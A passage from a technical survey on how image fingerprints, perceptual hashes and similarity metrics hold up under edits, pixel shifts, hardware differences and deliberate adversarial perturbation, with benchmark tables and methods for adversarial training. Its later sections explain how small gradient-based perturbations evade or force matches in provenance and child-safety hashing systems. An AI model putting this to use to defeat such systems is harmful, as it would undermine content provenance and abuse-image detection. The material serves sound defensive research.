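A rotation of 15° also takes PDQ to 0%. In the 64 × 64 image that PDQ analyses, this rotation moves a point at the middle of an edge by about 8 pixels. The finest patterns that PDQ keeps alternate between light and dark about every 4 pixels, so the rotation shifts them by a full light-dark cycle near the edges.

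ISCC is the only hash that survives padding with a border that adds 25% to the picture. It scores 100% because it trims uniform borders before computing its code. But it scores only 52% after added noise, compared with 100% for PDQ. The trimming may also contribute to this low score. Many of the test photographs have plain white backgrounds, and noise can leave no uniform border to trim, which changes the framing of the picture.

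Images pasted into something else are the hardest for every method:

| Method | Pasted onto another photograph | Pasted into a screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Best method overall | 58% | 18% |
| Best method licensed for commercial use | 21% | 4% |
| Any hash | 0% | 0% |

In the photograph test, the copy appears at half size and fills roughly a quarter of the resulting image, so a single descriptor mostly describes the surroundings. A system could compute descriptors for several parts of each query and search for all of them, but ten parts would require ten times as many comparisons and a stricter threshold to keep false matches equally rare.

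### Edits to part of an image

Replacing part of a picture leaves the rest in place, so a descriptor can often still find the original. Kazempourradi and colleagues made 6,000 partly edited images from 500 originals, changing 1%, 3%, 10% or 25% of the area. They pasted in material from other photographs, duplicated parts of the same picture, removed objects and filled the gaps, changed colours, or added labels with new text. They then compressed, shrank or slightly cropped some of the edited images.

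SSCD still ranked the original first for 97.9% of these images, DINOv2-S for 93.4%, PDQ for 74.6% and ISCC for 50.2%. With the threshold set for a query-level false-match rate of 1%, SSCD's score passed for 99% of the images with a 1% edit, but for only 33% of those with a 25% edit. A search tool that uses SSCD to show the closest result would therefore usually find the original, but an automatic matcher using this threshold would miss most of the 25% edits.

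The score depends partly on how much of the picture has changed, which doesn't reliably indicate whether its meaning has changed. A group photograph with one face swapped may differ from the original in only 1% of its area and would probably still match, whereas a product photograph with a harmless label over a quarter of it might not. Detecting doctored pictures therefore requires a separate comparison with the original, like the one described in the previous section.

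That comparison works quite well once the system has the right original. Kazempourradi and colleagues aligned each edited image with its original, using the SIFT points described earlier, and marked where the two differed. The alignment succeeded for 95.6% of the edits. They scored the marked areas by F1, which is 1 when the marked area matches the edited area exactly and falls as pixels are missed or wrongly marked. A simple blurred pixel difference scored 0.75 overall. It scored highest on replaced text (0.93) and lowest on objects that a neural network had removed and painted over (0.56), because filling in a plain background changes few pixels.

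If an edit counts as missed whenever the original isn't ranked first, the score falls only slightly with SSCD, to 0.73, but to 0.53 with PDQ and 0.35 with ISCC. Dividing the picture into tiles and comparing their PDQ hashes scored just 0.04 at the permitted rate of wrongly marked pixels. Compression alone flips bits in the hashes of such small tiles.

### A shift of one pixel

A change too small to notice can cause problems for a similarity metric even when nobody designed it to. In *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, Ghildyal and Liu (2022) studied small sideways shifts, which can leave two images slightly misaligned.

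The researchers first tested whether people notice small shifts. They cut 256 × 256 patches from 50 photographs, moved the cutting window by 0 to 9 pixels, and showed the original and shifted patches side by side. Thirty participants gave a total of 150 answers for each size of shift. They called the two patches the same 93.3% of the time with no shift, 80.7% with a one-pixel shift, 56.0% with two pixels and 34.7% with three. A one-pixel shift is close to invisible by this measure, even though the participants knew that some pairs might be shifted and so were probably more alert than ordinary viewers.

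Ghildyal and Liu then turned to BAPPS, in which a metric chooses which of two distorted images is closer to a reference. They shifted both distorted images by the same amount, left the reference in place and counted how often the choice changed:

rank-flip rate = (1/N) Σᵢ [the metric's choice for case i differs after the shift],

where N is the number of cases and the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. With a one-pixel shift, the standard LPIPS metric changed its choice in 2.8% of cases at 256 × 256 pixels and in 6.8% at 64 × 64, where one pixel is a larger part of the picture. In an example that Ghildyal and Liu showed to viewers, none of them changed their answer after such a shift, but LPIPS did.

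The flip rate understates the problem for a system with a threshold, because both distances can rise together, which leaves the choice unchanged but may push a copy past the threshold. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) reports evidence of this. Shifting the reference by two pixels lowered LPIPS's 2AFC scores by only a fraction of a point, but the scores of two versions of LPIPS fell by about 7 and 3 points on a test of whether people could see any difference between two images.

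Much of the sensitivity comes from how networks shrink their feature maps. AlexNet, the network in the standard LPIPS, computes its first features only at every fourth pixel, an interval called the stride. Skipping positions can turn a small shift into a large change, which is called aliasing. For example, if a network keeps every second value of the row 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, it gets 1, 1, 1, but after a shift of one position it gets 0, 0, 0.

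Blurring before skipping prevents this. If each value becomes half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, every value inside the row is ½, and the shift makes no difference. Ghildyal and Liu adopted BlurPool, an existing method that adds such a blur wherever the network skips positions. They also shortened the stride of AlexNet's first layer, then retrained the metric on BAPPS images without adding shifted examples.

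| Version of LPIPS | Flips, 1 pixel | Flips, 2 pixels | Flips, 3 pixels | 2AFC score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, stride 4 | 2.87% | 3.92% | 3.74% | 70.65% |
| BlurPool, stride 2 | 1.46% | 1.82% | 2.25% | 70.67% |
| BlurPool, stride 1 | 0.66% | 1.13% | 1.83% | 70.42% |
| BlurPool before activation, stride 1 | 0.57% | 1.06% | 1.50% | 70.48% |

"Activation" is the step at which the network sets negative values to zero. Blurring before it worked best with a stride of 1, while blurring after it worked best with a stride of 2. Overall, the changes removed about four fifths of the one-pixel flips with almost no loss of agreement with people.

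BlurPool helped other networks as well. It lowered the one-pixel flip rate from 3.01% to 0.66% for VGG-16 and from 2.67% to 0.82% for ResNet-18. Some other changes mattered less:

- Extending the image further beyond its edges by reflection helped AlexNet, whose features otherwise carry information about their distance from the border. It didn't improve stability in VGG-16 or ResNet-18.
- A blur that the network learned for itself helped less than the fixed one.
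- Shortcut connections between layers, with a blur added, raised the 2AFC score but had little effect on stability.

Training data can also make a metric more stable under small shifts. PIM, the metric introduced in *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric*, learns from neighbouring video frames, which often contain such shifts. At 256 × 256 pixels, a one-pixel shift flips 0.79% of PIM's judgements, slightly more than for Ghildyal and Liu's metric. At 64 × 64, PIM flips less often, at 1.6% compared with 3.5%. Even the improved LPIPS is unsuitable for finding cropped copies, because a crop moves features much further than a few pixels.

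### Different hardware

A registry may compute a descriptor on one kind of machine when an owner registers an image and on another when somebody looks it up. Kazempourradi and colleagues processed the same 200 PNG files on both a server with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA graphics card, and an Apple laptop.

PDQ, pHash and ISCC produced identical codes on both machines. The learned descriptors differed only by rounding, with a cosine distance of at most 0.00014 between machines. By the bound in the previous section, this difference can change the distance to a reference by at most √(2 × 0.00014), or about 0.017, so only pairs that close to the threshold could be affected.

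Two older hashes were much less reliable. Marr–Hildreth, which detects edges, gave different codes for 89% of the images. Up to 64 of its 576 bits changed, and 23 of the 200 images no longer matched themselves at its own threshold. The wavelet hash wHash differed on 14% of images, by up to 31 of its 64 bits, which is about the difference expected between unrelated images. Both hashes apply filters whose rounding depends on the processor, and a tiny rounding difference can flip a bit when a value is very close to the cut-off.

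Testing with PNG files doesn't cover every source of variation, because they decode to the same pixels on any machine. In a separate video test, both machines decoded identical frames, but the same software library then converted them to red, green and blue values slightly differently. This flipped up to 2 of the 256 bits in an invisible watermark. An operator should therefore test the whole process, starting from the file formats that users upload, and use the same colour conversion everywhere.

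### Watermarks that move fingerprints

Provenance services may use an invisible watermark and a fingerprint together, since each can recover some copies that the other misses. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested TrustMark, a watermark that carries an identifying key, and the DINOv2-S fingerprint on the same edited copies. TrustMark recovered the key from 62% of them, DINOv2-S identified 61%, and at least one of the two succeeded on 69%. The watermark did better on copies with noise or added text, and the fingerprint on those with padding or a 5° rotation. Neither worked well on large crops, rotations of 15° or more, or screenshots. For DINOv2-S, this is partly because of the strict threshold, since it often still ranks a cropped copy's original first.

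Adding the watermark is also an edit, and it can move the fingerprint. The table gives the share of watermarked images that no longer matched their own unmarked originals, before any other change:

| Fingerprint | No longer matched |
|---|---|
| ISCC | 62.0% |
| SSCD | 17.7% |
| DINOv2-S | 5.7% |
| PDQ | 0.3% |

TrustMark's change is very faint, at about 42 dB, and smaller than the mildest compression in the previous section's table. Kazempourradi and colleagues attribute ISCC's failures to the border trimming that makes it so good with padding. A barely visible pattern on a white background changes how much ISCC trims, so it computes its code from a differently framed picture. They don't explain SSCD's result.

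Adding a watermark after computing the fingerprint also makes edited copies harder to detect. ISCC detected only 19% of edited, watermarked copies when the registry held codes of the unmarked originals, compared with 47% when it held codes of the watermarked versions. A service that uses both methods should therefore add the watermark first and compute the fingerprint from the image it publishes.

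## Testing deliberately chosen small changes

In the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, 94% of images still matched their unmarked originals under DINOv2-S after an invisible watermark was added. No images matched after perturbations computed specifically to change the descriptor, although these were about half the size of the watermark. Tests with ordinary changes are therefore a poor guide to how a system performs when someone chooses the change deliberately.

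### The largest shift within a budget

For a query x, a reference r and a perturbation budget ε, the worst case for evasion is

max d(x + δ, r) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where x + δ must still be a valid image. Evasion is possible if this maximum exceeds the match threshold τ. For a forced match, x is an unrelated image, and the tester looks for the smallest possible d(x + δ, r) and checks whether it is at or below τ. Some testers turn the question round and look for the shortest δ that changes the decision.

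Trying every perturbation is out of the question. If each value may move by up to two grey levels either way, a 224 × 224 colour image has about 5 to the power of 150,528 altered versions. Testers follow the gradient instead. The gradient g lists, for each pixel value, how fast the distance rises as that value increases, so for small changes

d(x + δ, r) ≈ d(x, r) + g·δ.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the best change moves every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the distance, which gives a shift of ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). Under an ℓ2 budget, the best change moves the image along the gradient g, which gives a shift of ε‖g‖₂. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes the ℓ∞ change in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the budget. PGD usually finds larger shifts because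 the gradient changes along the way.

Neither method is sure to find the true maximum, so a harmful perturbation may exist even when a search fails to find one. A search that starts from an exact copy never moves, because the distance between an image and itself is zero, its lowest possible value, and every slope there is also zero. This result could be mistaken for perfect stability. Starting from a very slightly altered copy avoids the problem.

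### Why random noise gives the wrong answer

Suppose every slope in the gradient has a size of 0.0005. Changing one value by two grey levels moves the distance by 0.000004. If all 150,528 values change by two grey levels in the direction that raises the distance, the effects add up to about 0.59. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and the typical shift is about 0.0015, smaller by a factor of about 388, the square root of 150,528.

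Repeating the random test doesn't help much in finding the small changes that an attacker could deliberately choose. The largest shift among a million random perturbations would be about five times the typical one, or 0.008. An operator could test all of them and see no missed copies, but an attacker could still evade the system with a change of the same size.

Fawzi (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that linear classifiers tolerate more random noise than worst-case perturbation by a factor proportional to √n, where n is the number of input dimensions. Fawzi's *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the comparison to nonlinear classifiers, with limits that depend on how sharply the boundary between two classes curves. It also covers an attacker who can choose the worst perturbation only within a random subset of directions. For a linear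 classifier, an attacker limited to m of the n directions needs a perturbation about √(n/m) times as long as the worst case, so an attacker limited to a random 1% of directions needs one about ten times as long.

### What the attacker knows

Computing a gradient requires access to the model. In a white-box test, the tester has the network, the comparison rule, the threshold and the details of any defence. This is realistic for published methods such as DINOv2 and PDQ, which anyone can download.

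An attacker who doesn't have the model can either submit images and learn from the results, or compute a perturbation on other models and hope that it also works on the target. A transfer test measures whether it does. Sun and colleagues call both approaches "black-box".

White-box and black-box attacks can give very different results. Sun and colleagues attacked eight learned hashes and descriptors, including SSCD, with three budgets. Averaged over the budgets, white-box evasion succeeded 98.6% of the time and black-box evasion 20.6%. The white-box rates were all above 94%, while the black-box rates ranged from zero, for two hashes trained to be robust, to 73.1%, for SSCD. A low black-box rate may therefore depend on the model staying secret and on attackers having no better substitute model than the tester had.

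### Two tests of DreamSim

Ghazanfari and colleagues first tested whether small perturbations change DreamSim's agreement with people. Using APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, they perturbed only the reference image in each of the NIGHTS triplets described earlier. DreamSim's 2AFC score, which would be 50% for guessing, fell from 96.2% to 46.3% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to 16.7% at 1.0 and to 0.9% at 2.0.

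In a 224 × 224 image, a change of length 0.5 has a root-mean-square size of only a third of a grey level per value, and saving the result as an ordinary image file would probably round much of it away. The score at 0.5 is therefore good evidence of how sensitive the metric is, but weaker evidence about files that somebody could upload. The results at 2.0 don't have this problem, because the root-mean-square change there is 1.3 grey levels.

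DreamSim combines tuned versions of DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP, but this didn't protect it against small changes. At the budget of 0.5, it scored between DINO alone, at 81.9%, and CLIP alone, at 29.9%.

A flipped choice doesn't necessarily involve a large shift, since the two candidates may be almost equally far from the reference. Ghazanfari and colleagues therefore also measured the shift itself. For 500 ImageNet photographs, they searched for the perturbation that maximises

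‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂² with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 1.0,

and then computed the DreamSim distance between each photograph and its perturbed version. The mean distance rose from 0 to about 0.6. A 1-Lipschitz descriptor of length 1 could move by at most 1.0 in a straight line under this budget, which limits the cosine distance to 1.0²/2 = 0.5. DreamSim's average shift exceeds even that limit, while the shifts for LipSim, the 1-Lipschitz metric that Ghazanfari and colleagues built, stayed close to zero.

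Raising the threshold to 0.6 would be impractical because it would accept photographs of something else along with these copies, as the earlier comparison with equally distant pictures showed.

### Flipping judgements that people agree on

DreamSim is not unusually fragile. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested a wide range of metrics, from plain ℓ2 distance to recent neural networks. They kept only the 12,227 of 36,344 BAPPS test cases in which all five participants had chosen the same image as closer to the reference. They then perturbed the image that the metric rated closer, until the metric rated the other one closer or the search reached its step limit.

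The table covers the cases where the metric agreed with people before the attack. WaDIQaM-FR is a neural network trained to judge image quality, and DISTS compares the structure and texture of network features.

| Metric | Agreed with people at first | Flipped by FGSM | Flipped by PGD | Flipped by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 distance | 79.7% | 39% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 70% | 54% | 18% |
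| WaDIQaM-FR | 83.3% | 87% | 100% | 31% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 92.4% | 64% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 89.8% | 77% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 27% | 21% | 67% |

PGD could change each value by just under 4 grey levels and FGSM by about 6, so their columns can't be compared directly. Successful PGD attacks on LPIPS with AlexNet needed a root-mean-square change of only 1.3 grey levels. On these 64 × 64 patches, that is an ℓ2 length of about 0.6, close to the smallest budget in the DreamSim test.

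The one-pixel search needs only the metric's output, not access to the network, and can change the pixel by any amount. Ghildyal and Liu consider this change hard enough to see, though a white dot on a dark 64 × 64 patch could well be visible. They also judged the other perturbations by eye and by their size, without asking participants to compare the images again.

No metric in the table is stable under all three attacks. DISTS looks most stable under PGD and FGSM, but changing a single pixel flips two thirds of its judgements. SSIM shows the opposite pattern. A tester who tried only one kind of attack could easily recommend the wrong metric.

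Plain ℓ2 distance does comparatively well because, by the triangle inequality, it can never change by more than the length of the perturbation. Neural metrics lack this 1-Lipschitz property. But ℓ2 matches human judgments less often than any other metric in the table, and a small perturbation can still flip its ranking of two candidates that are nearly the same distance from the reference.

That gap between the candidates affects the flip rate for every metric. The two distances from LPIPS with AlexNet differed by 0.169 on average when its judgement matched people's, and by 0.024 when it didn't. PGD flipped 78% of the matching judgements and 99% of the others. Ghildyal and Liu chose cases with a clear winner, so the flip rates on a full set of comparisons would probably be higher.

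They also ran a transfer test with LPIPS (AlexNet) as the source. Instead of changing pixel values directly, they first warped each image very slightly. They kept 2,726 cases in which the warp flipped LPIPS's judgement and the change was hard to see, and then gave the same warped images to the other metrics. Adding 20 steps of PGD to the warp made it transfer better:

| Metric | Flipped by the warp alone | Flipped by the warp and PGD |
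|---|---|---|
| WaDIQaM-FR | 3% | 11% |
| ℓ2 distance | 4% | 12% |
| Shift-tolerant LPIPS with AlexNet | 4% | 13% |
| DISTS | 6% | 33% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 6% | 43% |
| E-LPIPS | 21% | 33% |
| PIM (smaller version) | 31% | 39% |

WaDIQaM-FR is among the most stable metrics here, although white-box PGD flipped nearly all its judgements. PIM was among the best metrics under one-pixel shifts in the previous section but does worst under the warp, so tolerance of one kind of small movement evidently doesn't carry over to another. The shift-tolerant LPIPS does much better than PIM, but a transfer test doesn't measure how it would perform against perturbations computed directly on it.

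### Evasion and forced matches at a fixed threshold

The tests of DreamSim and the BAPPS metrics measure distances and choices without fixing a false-match rate. Kazempourradi and colleagues fixed one when they attacked image descriptors and hashes, using 100 registered product photographs for each setting. They let each pixel value change by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 grey levels. After each search, they rounded the image to whole grey levels and ran the real descriptor or hash on it, so every success is an image that can be saved as a file.

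| Method | White-box evasion at 2 grey levels | Forced matches |
|---|---|---|
| ISC21 winner | 100% | 87% at 4 levels, 100% at 8 |
| SSCD | 100% | 60% at 4 levels, 97% at 8 |
| DINOv2-S | 100% | 36% at 8 levels |
| OpenCLIP | 100% | 5% at 8 levels |
| PDQ | 22% | 6% at 16 levels |
| ISCC | 81% | 4% at 16 levels |

The evasion figures use the match threshold that gives one false match in ten million comparisons. Every learned descriptor tested in this way lost all its matches at the smallest budget. With 100 successes in 100 attempts, the true success rate is very likely above 96%. PDQ lost 22% of its matches at two grey levels, 56% at four and 97% at eight.

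Binary hashes give no useful gradient because each bit stays constant until it flips. Kazempourradi and colleagues therefore ran the search on smooth approximations of the hashes. A perturbation that works on the approximation can fail on the real hash, so a better search might find more evasions than these figures show.

The transfer test used perturbations of up to eight grey levels, computed on DINOv2-S, SSCD and OpenCLIP together. The perturbations evaded SSCD and every version of DINOv2. The results for SSCD and DINOv2-S are white-box results, because both models were used to compute the perturbations. The larger DINOv2 model was not, so the perturbations did transfer within the DINOv2 family. They evaded the ISC21 winner for only 10% of images, and PDQ for none.

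The 256-bit version of DINOv2-S also no longer matched the perturbed images. Keeping this version's random matrix secret gives an operator little protection against evasion, because the perturbation changes the underlying descriptor.

ISCC missed about half of the images in the transfer test at every budget, including 54% at two grey levels. These misses probably have little to do with transfer, because ISCC's border trimming already made it sensitive to a faint watermark.

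A forced match counted only if the chosen reference became the closest in the whole registry and passed the threshold. This test and the transfer test used a threshold that allowed one false match in a million comparisons, which is looser than the threshold for white-box evasion. A looser threshold makes evasion harder and forced matches easier, so at the stricter setting the same perturbed images could not produce more forced matches and might produce fewer.

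Forcing a match is harder than evading one because the descriptor has to move close to one particular point, whereas evasion can push it in whichever direction it moves most easily. This holds even when the forced match requires less movement. In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.30, the descriptor of an exact copy has to move about 0.77 to escape a match. An unrelated image whose descriptor is at right angles to the reference has to move only √2 − √0.60, or about 0.64, to produce one.

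For PDQ, a forced match is even harder. Most of the 128 or so bits that differ between two unrelated codes have to flip, including many whose coefficients lie far from the median, while the rest stay the same. At the 16-level budget, PDQ still gave only 6% forced matches, although the altered images had a PSNR of 28.9 dB, a larger change than any of the compression levels listed earlier produced.

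### Does smoothness explain the forced matches?

The descriptors that recognise the most edited copies are also the easiest to steer towards a chosen reference. Kazempourradi and colleagues argue that this is because similarity changes smoothly with the pixels, which keeps copies matched after ordinary edits but also gives an attacker a reliable gradient to follow.

The explanation is partly right, but it depends on what "smooth" means. If it means that the slopes change little from one image to a slightly altered one, smoothness helps an attacker, because the gradient remains a good guide over many steps. But "smooth" can also mean that the slopes are small in every direction, as a Lipschitz bound guarantees. Such a descriptor is stable and hard to steer, because no perturbation within the budget moves it far. The descriptors in the benchmark evidently have steep slopes in some directions,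 since two grey levels were enough to evade all of them.

Smoothness also doesn't explain why the learned descriptors differ so much from each other. All four in the table have gradients good enough for evasion on every image, yet forced matches at eight grey levels range from 5% for OpenCLIP to 100% for the ISC21 winner.

The match threshold may explain more of this difference. OpenCLIP needs a very strict threshold, as seen earlier in its detection rates, so a perturbed image must be extremely close to the target to match. The ISC21 winner and SSCD learned to spread unrelated images apart, so they can accept a larger region around each reference without causing more accidental matches. A larger region includes more edited copies, but it is also easier for a perturbed image to reach. The order of the methods is consistent with this explanation: the ISC21 winner detects the most edited copies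 at the strict threshold, followed by SSCD, DINOv2-S and OpenCLIP, and forced matches succeed in the same order.

Four descriptors are too few for a firm conclusion. It would help to know whether each perturbed image passed the threshold and how its distance from the target compared with the usual distance between unrelated images.

The descriptor with the best detection rate may also be the one most open to forced matches. Kazempourradi and colleagues conclude that a provenance service should use a match to find a possible record, which it still has to confirm, and never as proof that an image is authentic.

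### Hashes used in child safety

Researchers disagree about the hashes that companies use, or have proposed using, to find known child abuse images. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel say that the false matches and misses they found in PhotoDNA and NeuralHash cast serious doubt on using either for large-scale scanning of people's devices. In *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) found PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash notably resistant to black-box evasion under realistic limits on visible distortion, the number of queries and the change in the hash. Both findings can be true because accidental errors among ordinary photographs are a different problem from deliberate evasion by an outsider.

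### What a sound test has to include

As with ordinary changes, a test has to use a match threshold fixed in advance. It also has to report false matches alongside evasion. In an extreme example, Sun and colleagues added a defence to C-PDQ, a learned hash trained for provable robustness, and measured no evasion in white-box tests, black-box tests or tests with ordinary edits. But C-PDQ matched every pair of unrelated images, both before and after they added the defence. With the same defence, a related hash, C-PDNA, had no evasion in the white-box and black-box tests but matched 5.7% of unrelated pairs. At that rate, each query would produce about 570,000 false matches in a registry of ten million images. Testers should also attempt forced matches, because a low rate of accidental matches does not protect against deliberate ones.

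A robustness test needs an attack suited to the defence. If Kazempourradi and colleagues had followed the gradient of the hash bits directly, they would have found slopes of zero and no evasions, and PDQ would have looked perfectly robust. When a defence adds random noise, an attacker can't predict the noise in any one comparison, but can look for a perturbation that works on average over many random draws. The white-box attacker in Sun and colleagues' tests therefore knows how the defence works, but not which noise it will draw.

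Testing a metric against several kinds of attack is just as important. E-LPIPS, which averages LPIPS over many randomly transformed copies of the images, was designed to resist attacks. Yet in Ghildyal and Liu's transfer test, the slight warp flipped 21% of E-LPIPS's judgements, compared with 6% for LPIPS with VGG.

A report has to state what the attacker knows and how much the attacker may change the image, along with the image size and the scale of the pixel values. One of Sun and colleagues' budgets is an ℓ2 length of 40. For a 224 × 224 image with values from 0 to 1, that is a root-mean-square change of 26 grey levels per value, which is plainly visible. With values from 0 to 255, it is a tenth of a grey level. Results at several budgets are more useful than a single figure because stability can vary greatly with the budget. PDQ, for example, looks fairly stable at two grey levels but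 has almost no resistance to attack at eight.

An attacker with full knowledge of DINOv2-S changed each pixel value by at most two grey levels and made 100 out of 100 registered photographs fail to match their references. The match threshold allowed one false match in ten million comparisons.

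## Training a metric to be stable

Training on ordinary edits doesn't make a descriptor stable under deliberately chosen changes. SSCD was trained on randomly edited copies, yet perturbations of two grey levels made all 100 test photographs fail to match their references. Random edits almost never change the pixels in the most damaging direction, so the training loss hardly penalises a descriptor for changing sharply in that direction.

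Adversarial training adds these worst cases to the training data. It repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of images and search, usually with a few steps of PGD, for the perturbation of each image that does the current model the most damage within a budget ε.
2. Compute the loss on the perturbed images.
3. Adjust the model's weights to lower that loss.
4. Take a new batch and search again, because the old perturbations may no longer be the worst ones.

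If θ stands for the model's weights and ℓ for the loss, the goal is to minimise, over θ, the average across images of

max ℓ(θ, x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The search makes training expensive. With ten search steps, each update takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

A model trained only to minimize the distance between the descriptors of an image and its perturbed version can bring that distance to zero by giving every image the same descriptor. Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images*, first tried a loss of this kind for DINOHash, a 96-bit hash built on DINOv2, and their model collapsed in this way. The loss therefore needs something else to keep the descriptors of different images apart, such as human judgments, class labels or the outputs of the original model.

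### R-LPIPS: human judgments as the anchor

An early attempt came from Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*. They kept LPIPS's original training task, which is to predict how people vote on the triplets in BAPPS, and perturbed one of the two distorted images at each step:

min over w, θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of CE[g(d(x, x₀ + δ), d(x, x₁)), h].

Here x is the reference, x₀ and x₁ are the distorted images, and h is the share of votes for one of them. The small network g, with weights θ, turns the two distances into a predicted share, and the cross-entropy CE measures how wrong the prediction is. Training changes only θ and the weights w that LPIPS applies to the features from a frozen AlexNet.

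This preserved agreement with people but added little stability. Averaged over the six kinds of distortion in BAPPS, R-LPIPS has a 2AFC score of 69.2% on unaltered images, compared with 69.8% for LPIPS. When PGD perturbs x₀ by up to eight grey levels, R-LPIPS scores 62.4% and LPIPS 59.9%. The largest gain, about five points, is on distortions produced by neural networks, and R-LPIPS does slightly worse than LPIPS on colour changes. The gain is probably small largely because the network is frozen, so new weights can reduce the influence of an unstable feature but can't make the feature itself stable.

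In a second test, Ghazanfari and colleagues perturbed ImageNet photographs by up to 0.05 per value, about 13 grey levels, to move their features as far as possible. Nearly all the LPIPS distances between the photographs and their perturbed versions exceeded 0.5, a level at which earlier research suggests people notice a difference. R-LPIPS distances stayed well below 0.5, even when the perturbations targeted R-LPIPS itself. But training also changed the weights that set the scale of the distance. Without the R-LPIPS distances between unrelated images, the test can't show whether R-LPIPS is more stable or all its distances shrank.

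A later attack by Croce and colleagues did far more damage, lowering the BAPPS score of a version of R-LPIPS trained on perturbed references from 72.8% to 7.0% at a budget of only four grey levels. They perturbed the reference, enlarged the patches to 224 × 224 and ran 100 steps of APGD, so the results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Still, the original test evidently used an attack much weaker than the worst case.

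### FARE: the original descriptor as the anchor

Croce and colleagues retrained the whole image network instead. Their main method is FARE, which some of them had developed earlier for models that process both images and text. It uses two copies of the network. One copy, φ₀, stays frozen, and the other, φ, learns to minimise

L(x) = max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖₂² over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The descriptor of the perturbed image should be close to the one the frozen original model gives the clean image. A model that collapsed to the same descriptor for every image would have a large loss, because the original model's descriptors differ from image to image.

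The same loss also keeps the new descriptors of clean images close to the old ones. A perturbation of zero is within the budget, so

‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖₂ ≤ √L(x).

The triangle inequality then limits how far a perturbation can move the new descriptor:

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ 2√L(x).

These limits hold only for the true maximum, which the search approximates, and training makes L(x) small only on the training images. But they explain why CLIP's text encoder and the classifiers other developers have built on CLIP's descriptors still work with FARE's new image encoder. An operator would have to reset the match threshold, since even small shifts in the descriptors can change how close unrelated images are.

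Croce and colleagues made R-CLIP and R-DINO by applying FARE to CLIP and DINO in two passes over ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255. They also trained a version of R-CLIP with TeCoA, an older method that uses class labels. TeCoA's loss is small when a perturbed photograph's descriptor is closer to the text "A photo of" followed by the photograph's class name than to the text for any other ImageNet class. The loss isn't designed to preserve anything else in the original descriptor.

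### Agreement with people under attack

The next table gives 2AFC scores before and after an attack on the reference image. The attack can change the image by at most 4/255 in ℓ∞ norm or 3 in ℓ2 norm. The CLIP models use ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network.

| Metric | NIGHTS, clean | NIGHTS, ℓ∞ | NIGHTS, ℓ2 | BAPPS, clean | BAPPS, ℓ∞ | BAPPS, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
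| R-CLIP (FARE) | 90.6% | 74.3% | 66.1% | 74.0% | 19.0% | 6.0% |
| R-CLIP (TeCoA) | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.5% | 74.1% | 26.8% | 15.8% |
| DINO | 90.2% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 71.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| R-DINO (FARE) | 90.9% | 72.2% | 73.2% | 74.4% | 23.7% | 18.2% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| R-CLIP (FARE), tuned on NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% | 81.6% | 74.9% | 30.2% | 20.1% |

On NIGHTS, the ℓ∞ attack overturns every correct judgment by CLIP but only about 18% of those by the FARE version of R-CLIP. On BAPPS, which is much harder, R-CLIP keeps only 19.0%, probably because the two candidates are often almost equally far from the reference, so a small shift can reverse their order. Results by distortion type support this. R-CLIP agrees with people least often on deblurred images and interpolated video frames, and its scores under attack are also lowest on these, at 7.0% and 5.5%.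 On distortions produced by neural networks, where agreement is 86.5% before the attack, it keeps 34.1%.

The last row of the table is surprising because tuning on NIGHTS raised the score under attack from 74.3% to 85.6%, even though it used only unperturbed images. Croce and colleagues suspect that the tuned model relies on a few task-relevant features that adversarial training had already made stable. A simpler explanation may be that the tuning loss pushes the two candidates' distances apart by a margin, so an attacker has to move the descriptor further to reverse their order.

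### Retrieval and filtering under attack

For a test closer to practical search, Croce and colleagues used two collections of landmark photographs, from Oxford and Paris, with 70 queries each. The task is to find other photographs of the landmark in the query. The attack changes the query's pixels by up to four grey levels to push its descriptor as far as possible from its original value. Scores are mean average precision, which is 100% when every correct photograph ranks above every wrong one.

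| Metric | Oxford, clean | Oxford, attacked | Paris, clean | Paris, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 44.7% | 0.9% | 74.6% | 2.4% |
| DreamSim | 44.5% | 0.8% | 69.4% | 3.2% |
| R-CLIP (FARE) | 42.2% | 33.4% | 64.1% | 58.6% |
| R-CLIP (TeCoA) | 34.1% | 32.1% | 58.8% | 57.4% |
| R-DINO (FARE) | 33.0% | 30.6% | 57.5% | 54.0% |

Training for stability lowers retrieval scores on clean images. FARE lowers CLIP's clean score by 2.5 points on Oxford and 10.5 on Paris, and from 52.0% to 37.2% on a harder selection of Paris photographs. TeCoA, which did better on NIGHTS, loses more than FARE on both collections. Tuning on NIGHTS also lowers R-CLIP's clean Oxford score, from 42.2% to 34.6%. A developer who chose a model by its NIGHTS score would therefore pick the wrong one for this task.

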